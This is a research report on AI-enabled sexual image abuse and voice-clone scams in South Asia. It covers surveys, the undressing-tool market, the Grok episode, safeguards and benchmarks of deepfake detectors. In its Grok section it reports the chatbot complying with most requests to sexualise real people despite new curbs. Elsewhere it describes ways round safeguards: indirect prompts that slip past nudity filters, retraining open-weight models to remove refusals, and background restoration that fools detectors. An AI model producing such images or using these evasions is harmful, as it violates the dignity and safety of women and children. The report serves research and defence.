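Bangladesh has the best survey of the women whom online panels miss. The national statistics bureau and UNFPA, the United Nations Population Fund, ran a nationally representative survey of violence against women in 2024, after rounds in 2011 and 2015. UNFPA (2025) notes that the new round covers abuse through technology and separates slums from other areas. Interviewers spoke to 27,476 women in urban, rural, disaster-prone and slum areas, according to Dhaka Tribune's *Survey* (2025). Because the interviewers visited households, women didn't need an email address or an internet connection to take part.

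The Financial Express' *Three in four women in BD experience violence* reports that 8.3% of women with access to technology had experienced unwanted sexual communication, sexual blackmail, image-based abuse or controlling behaviour through technology. This is the most reliable figure for adult women in the region, but it is broad. It includes both a husband who controls his wife through her phone and a stranger who threatens to post a fake nude. It doesn't separate AI-made pictures from real ones, and it excludes voice-clone scams unless they are also sexual or controlling.

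The survey's estimate is probably also too low, since women may not tell an interviewer about a picture they have hidden from their families. The survey's project director writes in The Daily Star's *Combatting Violence Against Women* that 64% of survivors of violence of all kinds had told nobody and only 7% had sought legal help. Fewer than half of the women surveyed knew where to report violence, and 12.3% had heard of the government's helpline.

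BSS's *89pc female social media users face online violence at least once* (2026), from Bangladesh's state news agency, credits the same two organisations, the bureau and UNFPA, with a finding that nearly 89% of women on social media had faced online violence. Counting only social media users can't explain the gap between this figure and the 2024 survey's 8.3%. Under that survey's definition, 89% of social media users could be victims only if they made up no more than about 9% of women with access to technology, and 46% of all Bangladeshi women are online. The 89% must come from a much wider definition, a different sample or a mistake in the attribution. Until the questionnaire is available, the 8.3% is the safer figure.

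### Fake sexual images of Pakistani children

Only one representative South Asian survey in this report counts AI-made sexual images separately, and it covered children, not adults. For *Disrupting Harm in Pakistan* (2026), by ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF, interviewers visited randomly chosen households between February and November 2025 and surveyed 1,012 internet users aged 12 to 17. The children entered their own answers to the most personal questions on a tablet. Sixty of them, or 6%, reported at least one form of sexual exploitation or abuse through technology in the past year, and 12 said somebody had used AI to make fake sexual images or videos of them.

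The 12 children who reported an AI fake are 1.2% of the 1,012 surveyed. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF scale the 60 children up to 1.5 million nationally, and the same method gives about 300,000 for the 12. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 150,000 to 500,000. The response rate was 52%, and families who refuse a survey about sexual violence may differ from those who agree. A child may also never learn that a fake exists, or may be guessing that AI made it. Even the low end is thousands of times the 32 AI cases that Digital Rights Foundation's helpline recorded in 2025 from people of all ages. None of the abused children had contacted a helpline, the police or a social worker, and in 57% of incidents they had told nobody.

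The rates of reported abuse among girls (7%) and boys (6%) were not significantly different, but 94% of the helpline's AI cases involved women or trans women. Part of the contrast comes from what was measured, since half of the 60 children had received unwanted sexual images, which is different from having a fake nude made of them. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF don't divide the 12 AI cases by sex. But the professionals they interviewed said that boys stay silent because of ideas about masculinity, while girls are more exposed to extortion and may be taken out of school or forced into marriage. Boys and girls could experience similar abuse at similar rates and suffer very different consequences.

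Reported rates of abuse vary widely between countries. UNICEF's *Deepfake abuse is abuse* (2026) estimated in February that 1.2 million children in 11 countries had had their images turned into sexual deepfakes within a year. The rate was one in 25 in some countries and about one in 84 in Pakistan. By September the estimate was 1.1 million in nine countries, according to Polskie Radio, but the lower total reflects a different set of countries, not a fall. Pakistan is the only South Asian country among the 21 in UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026). Across those countries, about one internet-using child in five reported some form of abuse through technology, compared with one in 16 in Pakistan. The two measures differ slightly, and Pakistani children may well be safer online, but they may also be less willing to tell an interviewer about abuse.

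### Whether voice scams fall harder on women

None of these surveys compares women and men on voice scams.

| Survey | Who answered | Measures voice scams? | Compares the sexes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, 2023 | 1,010 online adults in India | Yes, by self-report | No |
| Falvey and Hackwood | About 500 online adults in India | Only AI scams in general | No |
| Posetti and colleagues | 641 women in 119 countries | No | No |
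| UNFPA and the Bangladeshi bureau | 27,476 women in Bangladesh | No | No |
| ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF | 1,012 children in Pakistan | No | Yes, for sexual abuse |

Most people in the Pakistani helpline's fraud caseload are men, which suggests that scammers may reach men more often, but the caseload covers every kind of fraud. The overwhelming share of women in deepfake pornography does not show that women are also the main victims of voice cloning, because offenders who make deepfake pornography want women's bodies, while those who clone voices want money from anyone.

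Women probably suffer differently from men when a scam succeeds. A woman who has sent household money to a stranger may have to explain it to a husband or in-laws who already think she shouldn't have a phone, and she may lose access to it. This is an inference, since the interviews with survivors were about pictures rather than scams.

Indian respondents to McAfee's survey said they would be most likely to answer a plea for money from a parent (46%), ahead of a partner (34%) or a child (12%), Free Press Journal reports. If scammers act on this, the voices of middle-aged mothers and fathers would be the most useful to clone, and their adult children would pay. The usual picture of an old woman tricked by a grandson's voice comes mostly from American and British cases. But the Indian answers may reflect a young online panel, and a survey of older women in villages could easily put sons first.

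A survey would need to be large to settle whether women receive these scam calls more often than men. If 2% of men and 3% of women had received such a call in the past year, researchers would need about 3,800 of each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. McAfee's sample of 1,010 Indians would be too small even if the company published results by gender. The interviewers should also avoid the word "AI", because respondents can't tell whether a voice was cloned. They could ask whether anyone had phoned or sent a voice note pretending to be a relative or friend in need of money, whether the voice sounded right, and whether the respondent paid. Then they could ask whose money it was, who found out, and whether the respondent still has the same use of a phone. Answers to the last three questions would show whether women suffer worse consequences from the same scam.

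## The supply of cloning and undressing tools, and the safeguards in them

Victims can rarely say which tool an offender used, so surveys and complaint records contain little information about where the fakes come from. The tools are easier to study because their sellers have to advertise and take payments. Researchers have found that undressing tools are cheap, easy to reach from an Indian phone, and often sold with no working safeguard. They have also found that a few restrictions had an effect, most clearly those the social network X placed on its chatbot Grok in January 2026. There is much less evidence about voice-cloning tools.

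### India's undressing market

Decode and Tattle spent three months on this market for the Pulitzer Center investigation that also covered the Babydoll Archi case, and found a business with several layers. A few large companies train general image and video models, which takes enormous computing power. Some of them publish a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone can download and alter this open-weight model. A developer can specialise it in a particular sex act with as few as twenty pictures or videos. Someone then puts the altered model on a server, and sellers connect Telegram bots to it. Every video model that Decode and Tattle analysed started from one open-weight family released by the Chinese company Alibaba.

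Most of the bots investigated passed pictures to the same server in Europe. If Telegram deletes a bot, the server keeps running and sellers can connect a replacement. The developer of one bot invites customers to copy it and earns money whenever anybody uses a copy.

Users of a typical bot upload one photograph and choose from a menu, and at least one bot returns the result in about a minute. Credit bundles cost from ₹1,019 to ₹71,900, but other sellers offer free trials and plans from ₹6 a week. Some bots accept UPI, India's instant bank-transfer system. Decode contacted two Indian agents, each working for several bots, who take rupees through UPI and convert them into credits for a margin, so customers don't need a foreign bank card or cryptocurrency. One bot with a Hindi menu had 43,604 monthly users and paid a 30% commission to people who brought in buyers.

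The company that runs UPI prohibits payments for obscene material, but didn't answer Decode's questions. Three central government bodies told Decode they had no information on how many complaints they had received about AI-made intimate imagery. The size of the Indian market is therefore unknown, and the bot's 43,604 users may include people in other countries and people who only tried the free version.

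### Websites and their visitors

The widest count of undressing websites is global and comes from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches online extremism and abuse. Its *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026) found 181 sites that would turn an uploaded photograph of a real person into a sexual image. Together they had 40.1 million unique visitors a month between December 2025 and March 2026, and the busiest had over nine million.

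Not all of those visitors made fake nudes, because the 181 sites include face-swapping, clothes-changing and general editing tools that people also use for harmless things. Somebody who visits three sites may also be counted three times. Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable too. The Institute cites a 2023 study that found 24 million monthly visitors to 34 providers. Its previous study, covered in 404 Media's *New Research Shows Deepfake Harassment Tools Spread on Social Media*, found 21 million monthly visits to 31 sites. The lists of sites differ, and one study counted visitors while the other counted visits, so although the market may well have grown, these figures can't show by how much.

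More than half of the visits to the ten busiest sites came from people who went directly to the address, a quarter came from unpaid search results, and 3.6% came from social media. Removing every promotional post from social media would therefore prevent few visits immediately, though it might reduce the number of people who learn the addresses.

The market is also more concentrated than the count of 181 sites suggests. The Institute examined 28 of them closely and found at least 12 groups of sites that each seemed to share an operator. Of the 181 sites, 104 used the American company Cloudflare to deliver their pages, as did 27 of the 31 sites that Decode and Tattle investigated. Cloudflare's service hides the location of a site's server, which makes the operator harder to trace. The Institute does not suggest that Cloudflare knew what these customers were doing.

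### The Grok episode

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, which also owns X. People on X can tag it in a reply, and it answers in public. In December 2025 xAI enabled it to edit pictures, so a stranger could reply to a woman's photograph, ask Grok to put her in a bikini, and have the result appear under her own post. As Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) point out in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, an offender previously had to find a tool, upload a photograph, make the fake in private and then post it somewhere, but Grok did all of this in response to one public request.

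On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, a New York Times analysis (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), found that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before this and more than 4.4 million in the nine days after. Several groups then estimated how many of the images were sexual.

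| Estimate | Period | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 January | Images that probably sexualised women, among 525,000 | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Images that sexualised anyone, among a random 20,000 | 65% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 February to 27 March | Conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok made it, among 50,041 | 3% |

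The first two figures differ mainly in what they include. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, in The Decoder, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that studies online hate, counted 12,995 sexualised images in its sample. The center's count included men as well as women, and anyone in swimwear. It also included 101 sexualised images of children, which would mean more than 23,000 across everything Grok posted. The researcher Genevieve Oh put the sexualised share higher still, at 85%, according to TechSpot. None of these estimates shows how many of the people pictured were real or had agreed to the images.

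Governments reacted within days. India's IT ministry sent X a formal notice demanding that it remove obscene material and file a compliance report, according to the news aggregator Zeale. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok. Britain, France, Malaysia and the European Union also opened inquiries or took complaints to prosecutors, so nobody can separate the effect of India's notice from that of the other governments' actions.

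On 8 or 9 January (reports differ), X limited image-making on Grok's public account to paying users. On 14 January it said the account would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing, for any user in any country. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* (2026) reports that X also promised Grok would refuse to make images of real people in bikinis, but only in places where such images are illegal.

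Tests soon found gaps in the rules. Conger and colleagues reported that Grok's public account mostly ignored requests to put women in bikinis but would still dress them in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and that the rules did not cover Grok's app or website. For Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), nine reporters uploaded photographs of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked the chatbot to undress or sexualise them. According to the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, it complied with 45 of 55 requests between 14 and 16 January. In 17 of those cases, the reporters had said that the picture would be used to humiliate the person.

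Fontana and colleagues provide the best later evidence on Grok's public account. They set up ten accounts that collected two million public conversations with Grok, about 51,000 of which contained an image Grok had made. An AI model flagged 2,643 as probable abuse, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with images that the researchers could analyse. In 57 confirmed cases the user wrote as if the picture showed themselves, and excluding these gives 2.94%. Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five-week period, and the share passed 6% on one day. These findings contradict the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's impression that Grok "appears to have stopped" making such pictures.

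The difference between 41% and 3% exaggerates the fall, because in January researchers counted sexualised images of any kind, while Fontana and colleagues counted only conversations with an explicit request about a real person. But even the unreviewed 2,643 would be only 5% of conversations, so the different definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* also reports that the public account was no longer producing such images on the same scale.

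The curbs may not explain all of the decline. The Institute found over 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's appearance between November and 1 April, most of them from the end of December to 11 January, with about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. If requests were already falling by 11 January, the paywall or fading novelty caused part of the decline before X introduced its stricter rule. No one used the same method to study the weeks before and after the change. Fontana and colleagues used their own accounts because X had refused their request for data in late 2025.

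They also found that nine users accounted for a fifth of the confirmed cases, and 170 repeat users for 56%. Only paying users could make images by then, so X presumably had billing details for many of these people and could have closed their accounts.

Users also rarely needed to ask explicitly for a nude. They asked Grok for a lower neckline, a transparent fabric or a different pose, and some asked it to add a second person in an embrace. A filter that looks for nudity would miss the embrace, which is close to the kind of picture that ruined women's standing in Chayn's interviews. Fontana and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may miss forms of intimacy specific to other cultures, so 3% may be too low by the standards of a family in Multan.

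### What each safeguard can stop

X's restrictions were refusals built into the service, the safeguard companies use most often. Several other kinds of safeguard act at different points between the training of a model and the sale of a finished tool.

| Safeguard | Who applies it | Evidence from before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Model developer | None known |
| Refusing requests | Service | Partial, from Grok and a few apps |
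| Checking consent | Service | None known |
| Blocking real people's likenesses | Service or model-sharing site | Partial, from Grok |
| Labels and watermarks | Developer or service | None known for these harms |
| Removing tools from app stores | Apple and Google | Partial, from January to June 2026 |
| Blocking adverts and payments | Platforms, banks and payment companies | None known |

A developer can leave nude pictures out of the training data so that the model never learns to draw a naked body well. This protects against casual misuse of the original model, until somebody retrains it on a small set of such pictures. It doesn't prevent fakes that show a woman fully dressed beside a man. Voice cloning has no equivalent safeguard, because the harm comes from whose voice the tool copies, and ordinary speech contains nothing harmful to leave out.

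**Refusals.** A service can check the words of a request, the uploaded photograph and the finished picture, and stop at any of these points. Because these checks belong to the service rather than the model, one app can block an image that the same model produces in another. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 study by the American watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found that Grok's own phone apps refused to undress a woman in a test photograph, but an unrelated chat app that used xAI's model edited the photograph to show her topless. The chat app's developer said he had not known the model could do this and tightened the settings.

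Services also differ in which images they refuse to make. One app in the same tests refused to remove a woman's top but then put her in a bikini. Another company told the testers that swimwear is not sexual content under any standard definition, but such a picture could still harm a woman if her in-laws received it.

Some services refuse requests that name a celebrity or show a famous face. These filters can't protect a student in Dhaka, because they cover only famous people. X's rule of 14 January was better in this respect, since it covered all real people. But enforcing it requires judging whether a person in a picture is real, which was one of the points on which Fontana and colleagues' human reviewers disagreed.

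**Consent.** Many undressing services have terms that require the consent of the person in the photograph, but none of the Telegram bots that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue analysed had any way to check it. Voice-cloning services could check more easily, but four of the six products that Consumer Reports, an American non-profit that tests products, assessed in March 2025 had no technical check that the speaker had agreed. Its researchers could clone a voice from publicly available audio after only ticking a box.

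A stronger check requires the speaker to read a set statement aloud and builds the clone from that recording, as one of the other two products did. Someone who has only a few of another person's voice notes can't supply that recording. But they could clone the voice with a service that has no check and use the clone to read the statement to a service that does, unless the second service can recognise synthetic speech. One company's safeguards therefore do little for people whose voices are already on other people's phones. The check also assumes the speaker consents freely, but a husband who controls his wife's phone can make her read the statement.

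Consumer Reports tested each product at one point in time, so its results can't show whether the four companies have improved since. The tests also didn't cover voice models that people download and run themselves.

**Labels and watermarks.** A provenance label consists of visible marks and hidden data. A tool can also add a watermark, which consists of tiny changes to the pixels or sound that people don't notice and only someone with the matching software can detect. Cropping can remove a visible mark, and a screenshot doesn't copy the hidden data. A watermark may survive both, but heavy compression or deliberate editing can weaken it.

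India's rules of February 2026 require labels on AI-made media, but sellers of undressing tools have a reason not to comply. A missing label is no evidence that a picture is real, since an offender will either choose a tool that doesn't add one or remove the label afterwards. A label would also do little to protect a woman whose family objects to any talk about her. During a live phone call, a person who hears what sounds like their brother asking for hospital money won't check for a watermark.

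Labels could still help in ways that don't depend on the viewer. If the company cooperated, a watermark containing an account number could help police trace whoever made the picture. Labels also help researchers. Fontana and colleagues could measure the problem as they did only because X's public data distinguishes images made by Grok from those uploaded by users.

### App stores, adverts and payments

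The companies that distribute these tools can act against many of them at once. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, from January 2026, examined whether Apple and Google do so. The group searched both app stores for terms such as "undress", added apps from a list supplied by the broadcaster CNBC, and tested them on AI-generated images of fictional women. It found 64 apps that could undress a woman or put her in minimal clothing. Google's store had 55 of them and Apple's had 47, with 38 in both. The apps had been downloaded 705 million times and had earned $117 million. Those totals cover all uses of the apps, including joke videos and virtual dressing rooms, so they don't measure abuse.

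After the group shared its list, Apple removed 27 of the apps by the group's count, and Google removed 31. In April the group searched again, this time testing the top ten results for each of seven search terms. It found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could digitally undress a woman. Apple then removed another 15 and Google another seven.

In March the Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found undressing apps using common search terms, but by June the same terms brought up none.

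Removals followed the publicity, and after the second round the openly advertised apps became hard to find by name. The two Tech Transparency Project counts don't show how far the total fell, because the group searched differently each time. The Institute's June result covers search terms, not what the remaining apps can do. An app listed as a face swapper may work just as well for an offender. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown universities tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores and found that 109 could make fake nudes and 16 more refused only some attempts, according to the news site Indicator.

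Some developers changed their products after the bad publicity. Two apps that had made nudes in January produced only bikini pictures in April. This is a small result, but the change would help in places where a nude does much more damage than a bikini picture.

Apple and Google also broke their own rules by running adverts for undressing apps in their stores and suggesting search terms that led to more of them, as the April searches showed. The Institute found more than 600 copies of one advert for an undressing tool on Facebook and Instagram between April and July 2025, despite Meta's commitment against promoting such tools. Meta eventually removed some adverts of this kind, but others seem to have run for months.

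Cutting off payments seems more promising because the sellers want money, but they already have ways round the banks. Michelle Ding, a researcher at Brown University, told Decode that removing individual apps is "an endless game of whack-a-mole" and that payment companies are a more vulnerable point. The Institute followed the payments on 28 sites and found that some offered to take a card and then settled the purchase in cryptocurrency. At least four accepted Telegram's in-app currency, which users can buy through Apple or Google, so both companies can end up handling money for a kind of tool they ban.

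UPI may offer a better way to intervene in India. UPI payments go to accounts at Indian banks, which should know who owns them. Closing an agent's account would cut off that source of payment for every bot the agent worked for, and both agents Decode reported on worked for several. Agents would be easy to replace, though, and nobody has measured whether closing accounts reduces the number of pictures people make.

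### Open-weight models and the easiest tool

Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can avoid nearly all of these measures. The refusals usually come from software around the model, which the user can leave out. If the developer trained the model to refuse, or filtered its training data, more training can undo the effect. There is no account to close and no log for the police to request, and the user doesn't need an app store. Deleting the model from a hosting site doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

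The sites where people share altered models partly show how many people do this. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 models on one site that users had tagged as producing the likeness of a celebrity. Users downloaded them almost 15 million times between November 2022 and December 2024. Of about 2,000 models of real people from two sites that the study examined more closely, 96% were of women. Some of the people labelled as celebrities were little known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took about twenty pictures of the person and perhaps fifteen minutes on a good home computer.

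At the time, the site's rules banned sexual pictures of real people in a model's advertising but didn't clearly ban the model itself. The site has since told Decode that it bans the name or likeness of any real person, sexual or not. But it still hosted models for making sexual images of South Asian women in general. According to the Pulitzer Center investigation, all but one of the models there with "Desi" (a word for South Asian) in their names were for this purpose. A ban on likenesses doesn't cover these models, which are the greater danger to private individuals because an undressing tool can combine a general model with a single photograph.

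Supporters of safeguards can reply that most offenders won't go to this trouble and will use whatever is easiest, so making the easy tools harder to misuse should still prevent a lot of abuse. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) found that less skilled users tended to gather on Reddit, where people shared links to 54 commercial undressing services. More skilled users preferred 4chan, an anonymous message board, which had 156 files for altering models to depict 141 female celebrities.

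The Grok episode is stronger evidence because it shows what happened when making these images suddenly became easier. Many undressing sites already existed in December 2025, some with free trials. Yet the number of images Grok posted rose fourteenfold in the nine days after Musk's post, and by the lowest estimate 1.8 million of them sexualised women. Conger and colleagues compare this with one of the largest forums for sexual deepfakes, which hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. Videos take longer to make than pictures, and Musk's post gave Grok wide publicity, but many of the people who used Grok this way had presumably never looked for an undressing site.

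This argument relies on a firmer division between easy and difficult tools than exists, because skilled people do the difficult part for others. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that 4chan users post photographs of women, ask others to digitally undress them, and praise those who do it as "wizards". The Telegram bots in India do the same for money. A classmate who can't alter a model himself can pay someone who has. Safeguards in the big companies' own products may therefore push offenders towards these sellers, and how many give up will depend on how hard the sellers are to find and pay.

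Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making sexual deepfakes, which found that a new law in the United States did not reduce activity on them. But members of such forums are probably the least likely to stop, so their behaviour is a poor guide to that of a schoolboy who tries an app because it came up in a search.

Extra effort should therefore deter jokers, classmates and the curious more than men who hold a grudge or do it for money. The man accused in the Babydoll Archi case spent heavily on tools, and Mahnoor's husband in Multan managed with cropped photographs. A blackmailer who runs a loan app can spread the price of a ₹1,019 bundle of credits over dozens of borrowers, so doubling the price would make little difference.

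## Tests of automatic detectors

Determined offenders can usually get a fake made, so much of the technical work on defence focuses on detecting fakes. The best detectors now identify almost every wholly synthetic recording in Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu when given the original file. They miss far more when the sound has been re-recorded from a loudspeaker, or when AI has changed only part of a real recording or photograph. Victims and police are more likely to have these re-recorded or partly altered files.

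### How detectors work

A detector learns from thousands of recordings or pictures that people have labelled real or fake. Most audio detectors convert a few seconds of sound into a chart of its energy at each frequency over time, then look for traces that speech generators leave. *Deepfake audio detection in low-resource languages* (Owais, Jadoon and colleagues, 2026), a study of Urdu, gives two examples of these traces: irregular breath noise and badly formed retroflex consonants, which speakers make with the tongue curled back. Many newer detectors take a large model already trained to transcribe speech and add a small part that sorts real from fake. Image detectors mostly rely on fine pixel patterns that differ between cameras and image generators.

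Detectors of this kind use no information about the event itself, such as whether a woman ever met the man beside her in the picture. Audio detectors also don't establish who is speaking, so the correct result for a fraudulent call in which a person imitates someone's brother is "not AI".

A detector gives each item a score and flags those above a threshold that its operator chooses. The hit rate is the share of fakes it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real items it flags. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more fakes through. To compare detectors without agreeing on a threshold, researchers use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes missed equals the share of real items flagged. At that threshold, a detector with an equal error rate of 10% misses one in ten fakes and flags one in ten real recordings, compared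 with half of each for random guessing.

### Speech in South Asian languages

Developers have trained most audio detectors on English or Chinese. To see how well such detectors work in India, Sharma, Ekbote and Gupta (2025) generated 4,000 hours of fake speech in 12 languages, including Bengali, Tamil and Urdu, for *IndicSynth*. They mixed samples of it with an equal amount of real speech and used the mix to test three public detectors trained on English.

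Girish, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) also covered 12 Indian languages in *Indic-CodecFake meets SATYAM*, but made their fakes by passing real speech through neural codecs, which are AI programs that compress and rebuild speech. Many new speech generators contain a neural codec. Samu, Islam and colleagues (2025) worked on Bengali in *Zero-Shot to Zero-Lies*.

| Study | Language | Equal error rate without training in the language | Equal error rate after training in it |
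|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | 12 Indian languages | 33–93% (one detector, AASIST) | Not tested |
| Girish and colleagues | 12 Indian languages | 40% (AASIST) | 12% (AASIST), 3% (their own model) |
| Samu and colleagues | Bengali | 46% | 24% |
| Owais and colleagues | Urdu | Not tested | 16% with a small training set, 0.5% with a larger one |

AASIST had an equal error rate of 0.83% on its original English test, so it did far worse on Bengali. The 93% error rate came from Bengali clips made with one particular speech generator. Guessing would give about 50%, so a rate of 93% means that AASIST separated real from fake clips quite well but labelled them the wrong way round. Reversing its answers would have cut the error to 7%, but nobody could have known to do that without first testing it on Bengali.

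Language is only part of the explanation. For Hindi, AASIST's error was 42% on fakes from one generator and 82% on fakes from another. The real Indian recordings also came from a different source than the English ones, with different speakers and microphones. Sharma and colleagues changed all of these at once, so their experiment can't show how much of the error comes from the language.

Girish and colleagues tested the effects of unfamiliar languages and unfamiliar codecs separately. When they trained on six languages and tested on the others, AASIST's error was 27% to 31%, compared with 6% to 7% for their own, much larger model. When they tested both models on types of codec absent from training, the errors were 14% and 5%. AASIST therefore did worse on unfamiliar languages than on unfamiliar codecs, while the larger model did fairly well on both.

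The 46% result for Bengali comes from general audio models that had not been trained to detect fakes in any language, so it is little evidence of whether fakes are hard to detect in Bengali. After training, the most accurate detector caught 99.5% of the fakes and classified 79% of all clips correctly. The accuracy and precision that Samu and colleagues report imply that it wrongly flagged about a third of the real clips.

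The Urdu result is excellent, but Owais and colleagues used the same speech generators for the training and test fakes, so the 0.5% shows how well a detector can do when its developers already know which tool the offender used. The mistakes the researchers examined came from short clips, background noise and strong regional accents, in which ordinary breathy or aspirated consonants resemble traces of synthetic speech. Detectors may therefore be more likely to flag the real voices of people with regional accents as fake.

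*IndicFake Meets SAFARI-LLM* introduced 4.2 million training samples in English and 17 Indian languages, and *IndieFake Dataset* (2025) added 27 hours of real and fake English speech from 50 Indian speakers.

Commercial detectors already far outperform public ones. Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M*, ran their company's detector on all the Hindi, Tamil, Bengali and Telugu fakes in IndicSynth, and it caught 741,577 of 741,594.

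That test included no real speech, because IndicSynth contains none, so a program that labelled every recording fake would have scored 100%. False alarm rates can differ sharply between neighbouring languages. On a set of European languages, the same detector wrongly flagged 22% of real Polish recordings but fewer than 5% in each of the other seven languages. It flagged only 0.3% of real Hindi clips from social media, which offers some reassurance for Hindi. Equivalent figures for Bengali, Tamil and Telugu would be more useful than a more precise hit rate. IndicSynth also leaves out Sinhala, Pashto and Balochi, so it provides no evidence on detection in the first language of most Sri Lankans or of many women in north-western Pakistan.

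### Recordings that have travelled

Laboratory clips go straight from the generator to the detector. *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) instead tested eleven detectors on 28 hours of real and fake speech by 180 public figures, collected from seven social media platforms. Equal error rates were between 40% and 50%, although most of the detectors had been nearly perfect on a standard English test. The three detectors whose results were broken down by language had error rates of 37%, 43% and 47% on Hindi, the only South Asian language in the collection.

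*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found the same drop on material that journalists, fact-checkers and other users had flagged as suspicious during 2024. Public audio detectors did little better than chance. The best of eight commercial ones was right 89% of the time, which probably overstates its accuracy, because the researchers relied partly on commercial detectors to label doubtful recordings. After they retrained the public detectors on some of the material, accuracy was still about 7% lower on languages other than English, 8% lower with background noise and 18% lower with music, which an offender can add to a clip in seconds.

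The commercial detector that Selvarajan and colleagues tested is newer than any of these, and its results show which conditions are still difficult.

| What the detector received | Share of fakes caught |
|---|---|
| Cloned voices, original files | 99.8% |
| Hindi fakes from social media | 79% |
| Cloned voices played through a loudspeaker and re-recorded | 58% |
| Real recordings with one word replaced by AI | 31–37% |
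| Clips in which less than a tenth of the sound is fake | 2–4% |

The table omits phone and WhatsApp compression because it had little effect on detection. The equal error rate was below 0.2% on English speech compressed the way WhatsApp or an old mobile network would compress it. Other detectors may do worse, but this result shows that compression alone is a solvable problem.

Re-recording is a bigger obstacle, and victims may have no other kind of evidence. A woman who gets a suspicious WhatsApp call could put it on speaker and record it with a second phone. In the test, the share of fake speech detected fell to 44% when the recording device was half a metre from the loudspeaker. Only 0.6% of real speech re-recorded the same way was wrongly flagged, so a warning would still be evidence that a voice was fake, but the lack of a warning would be very weak evidence that it was real.

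Small edits matter most for attacks on reputation. Somebody could replace one name in a genuine voice note so that a woman seems to be speaking affectionately to a man she barely knows. The detector gives one verdict for the whole file, and the real speech outweighs the fake word. Adjusting the warning threshold wouldn't help much, because the detector typically scored the missed clips as almost certainly real.

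Researchers also disagree about what should count as fake. Girish and colleagues label real speech as fake if it has passed through EnCodec, a neural codec. In the English test of phone lines, EnCodec is just one more way of transmitting a call, and real speech that has passed through it is still labelled real. If phone companies or messaging apps adopt neural codecs widely, a detector trained on data labelled the first way could flag ordinary calls as fake.

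### Pictures

Image detectors are weaker than audio detectors, and forwarding damages pictures more than sound. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reproduced forwarding by sending 20,000 real and AI-made pictures through WhatsApp, Facebook, Telegram and other services, between two and six times each. The pictures lost resolution and colour accuracy, and image detectors depend on fine detail. The detector in *Look Closer* (2026) was 93% accurate on clean pictures, 87% on pictures at half their original size, and 81% after JPEG compression, which most phones and platforms apply.

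Realistic AI pictures are even harder to detect. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes Chameleon, a test set of AI pictures that people had mistaken for photographs. Leading detectors do little better than chance on it. *Look Closer* reports one of the better results, from a detector that recognised 97% of the real photographs but only 38% of the AI pictures, even though the developers had chosen the version that did best on Chameleon.

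Undressing tools pose a particular problem for detectors because much of the resulting picture comes from a real photograph. When AI edits part of a picture, it usually leaves faint traces across all of it, which detectors pick up. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) shows that restoring the original background around the edited area cuts accuracy to about 55%, barely better than guessing. One commercial service, Sightengine, caught 12% of pictures restored this way. This may be a worst case, since few people who use an undressing bot would bother to restore the background, though the seller could automate that step.

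In Chandra and colleagues' collection of 2024 material, the best commercial image detector caught 71% of the fakes, and nearly everything it flagged was fake. Two kinds of detector error matter for shaming posts. The public detectors that the team retrained were about 9% less accurate on pictures with text over them, such as an insulting caption. Video detectors had trouble, even after retraining, when the body or setting had been changed rather than the face.

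### How many warnings would be right

How often a detector's warnings are correct depends on how common fakes are among the things it checks, as well as on its hit rate and false-alarm rate.

If a phone company checked a million calls and one in 10,000 used a cloned voice, there would be 100 cloned calls and 999,900 genuine ones. A detector that catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 1% of genuine calls would give 95 correct warnings and 9,999 false ones, so under 1% of its warnings would be correct. People would soon learn to ignore them, and anyone who didn't might hang up on a brother who really was calling from a hospital.

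The false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,500 for even half the warnings to be right. On the English test, Selvarajan and colleagues report that their detector caught 99.94% of fakes with a false-alarm rate of 0.16%. That is very good, but it would still produce 1,600 false warnings for every 100 correct ones. In another test, the detector flagged none of 10,573 real recordings. A sample of that size can't rule out a true rate of about 0.03%, which would mean nearly 300 false warnings per million calls. Showing that a detector is safe to run on everyone's calls would take hundreds of thousands of genuine recordings in each language, made on the cheap phones people use.

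A detector's warnings are much more reliable if it only checks suspicious calls. If one in ten calls from unknown numbers claiming to be a relative in trouble used a cloned voice, 91% of the first detector's warnings would be correct. But it would still miss one clone in 20 and would not catch human mimics. The family mainly needs to know whether the relative is in hospital, which they can check by ringing his own number.

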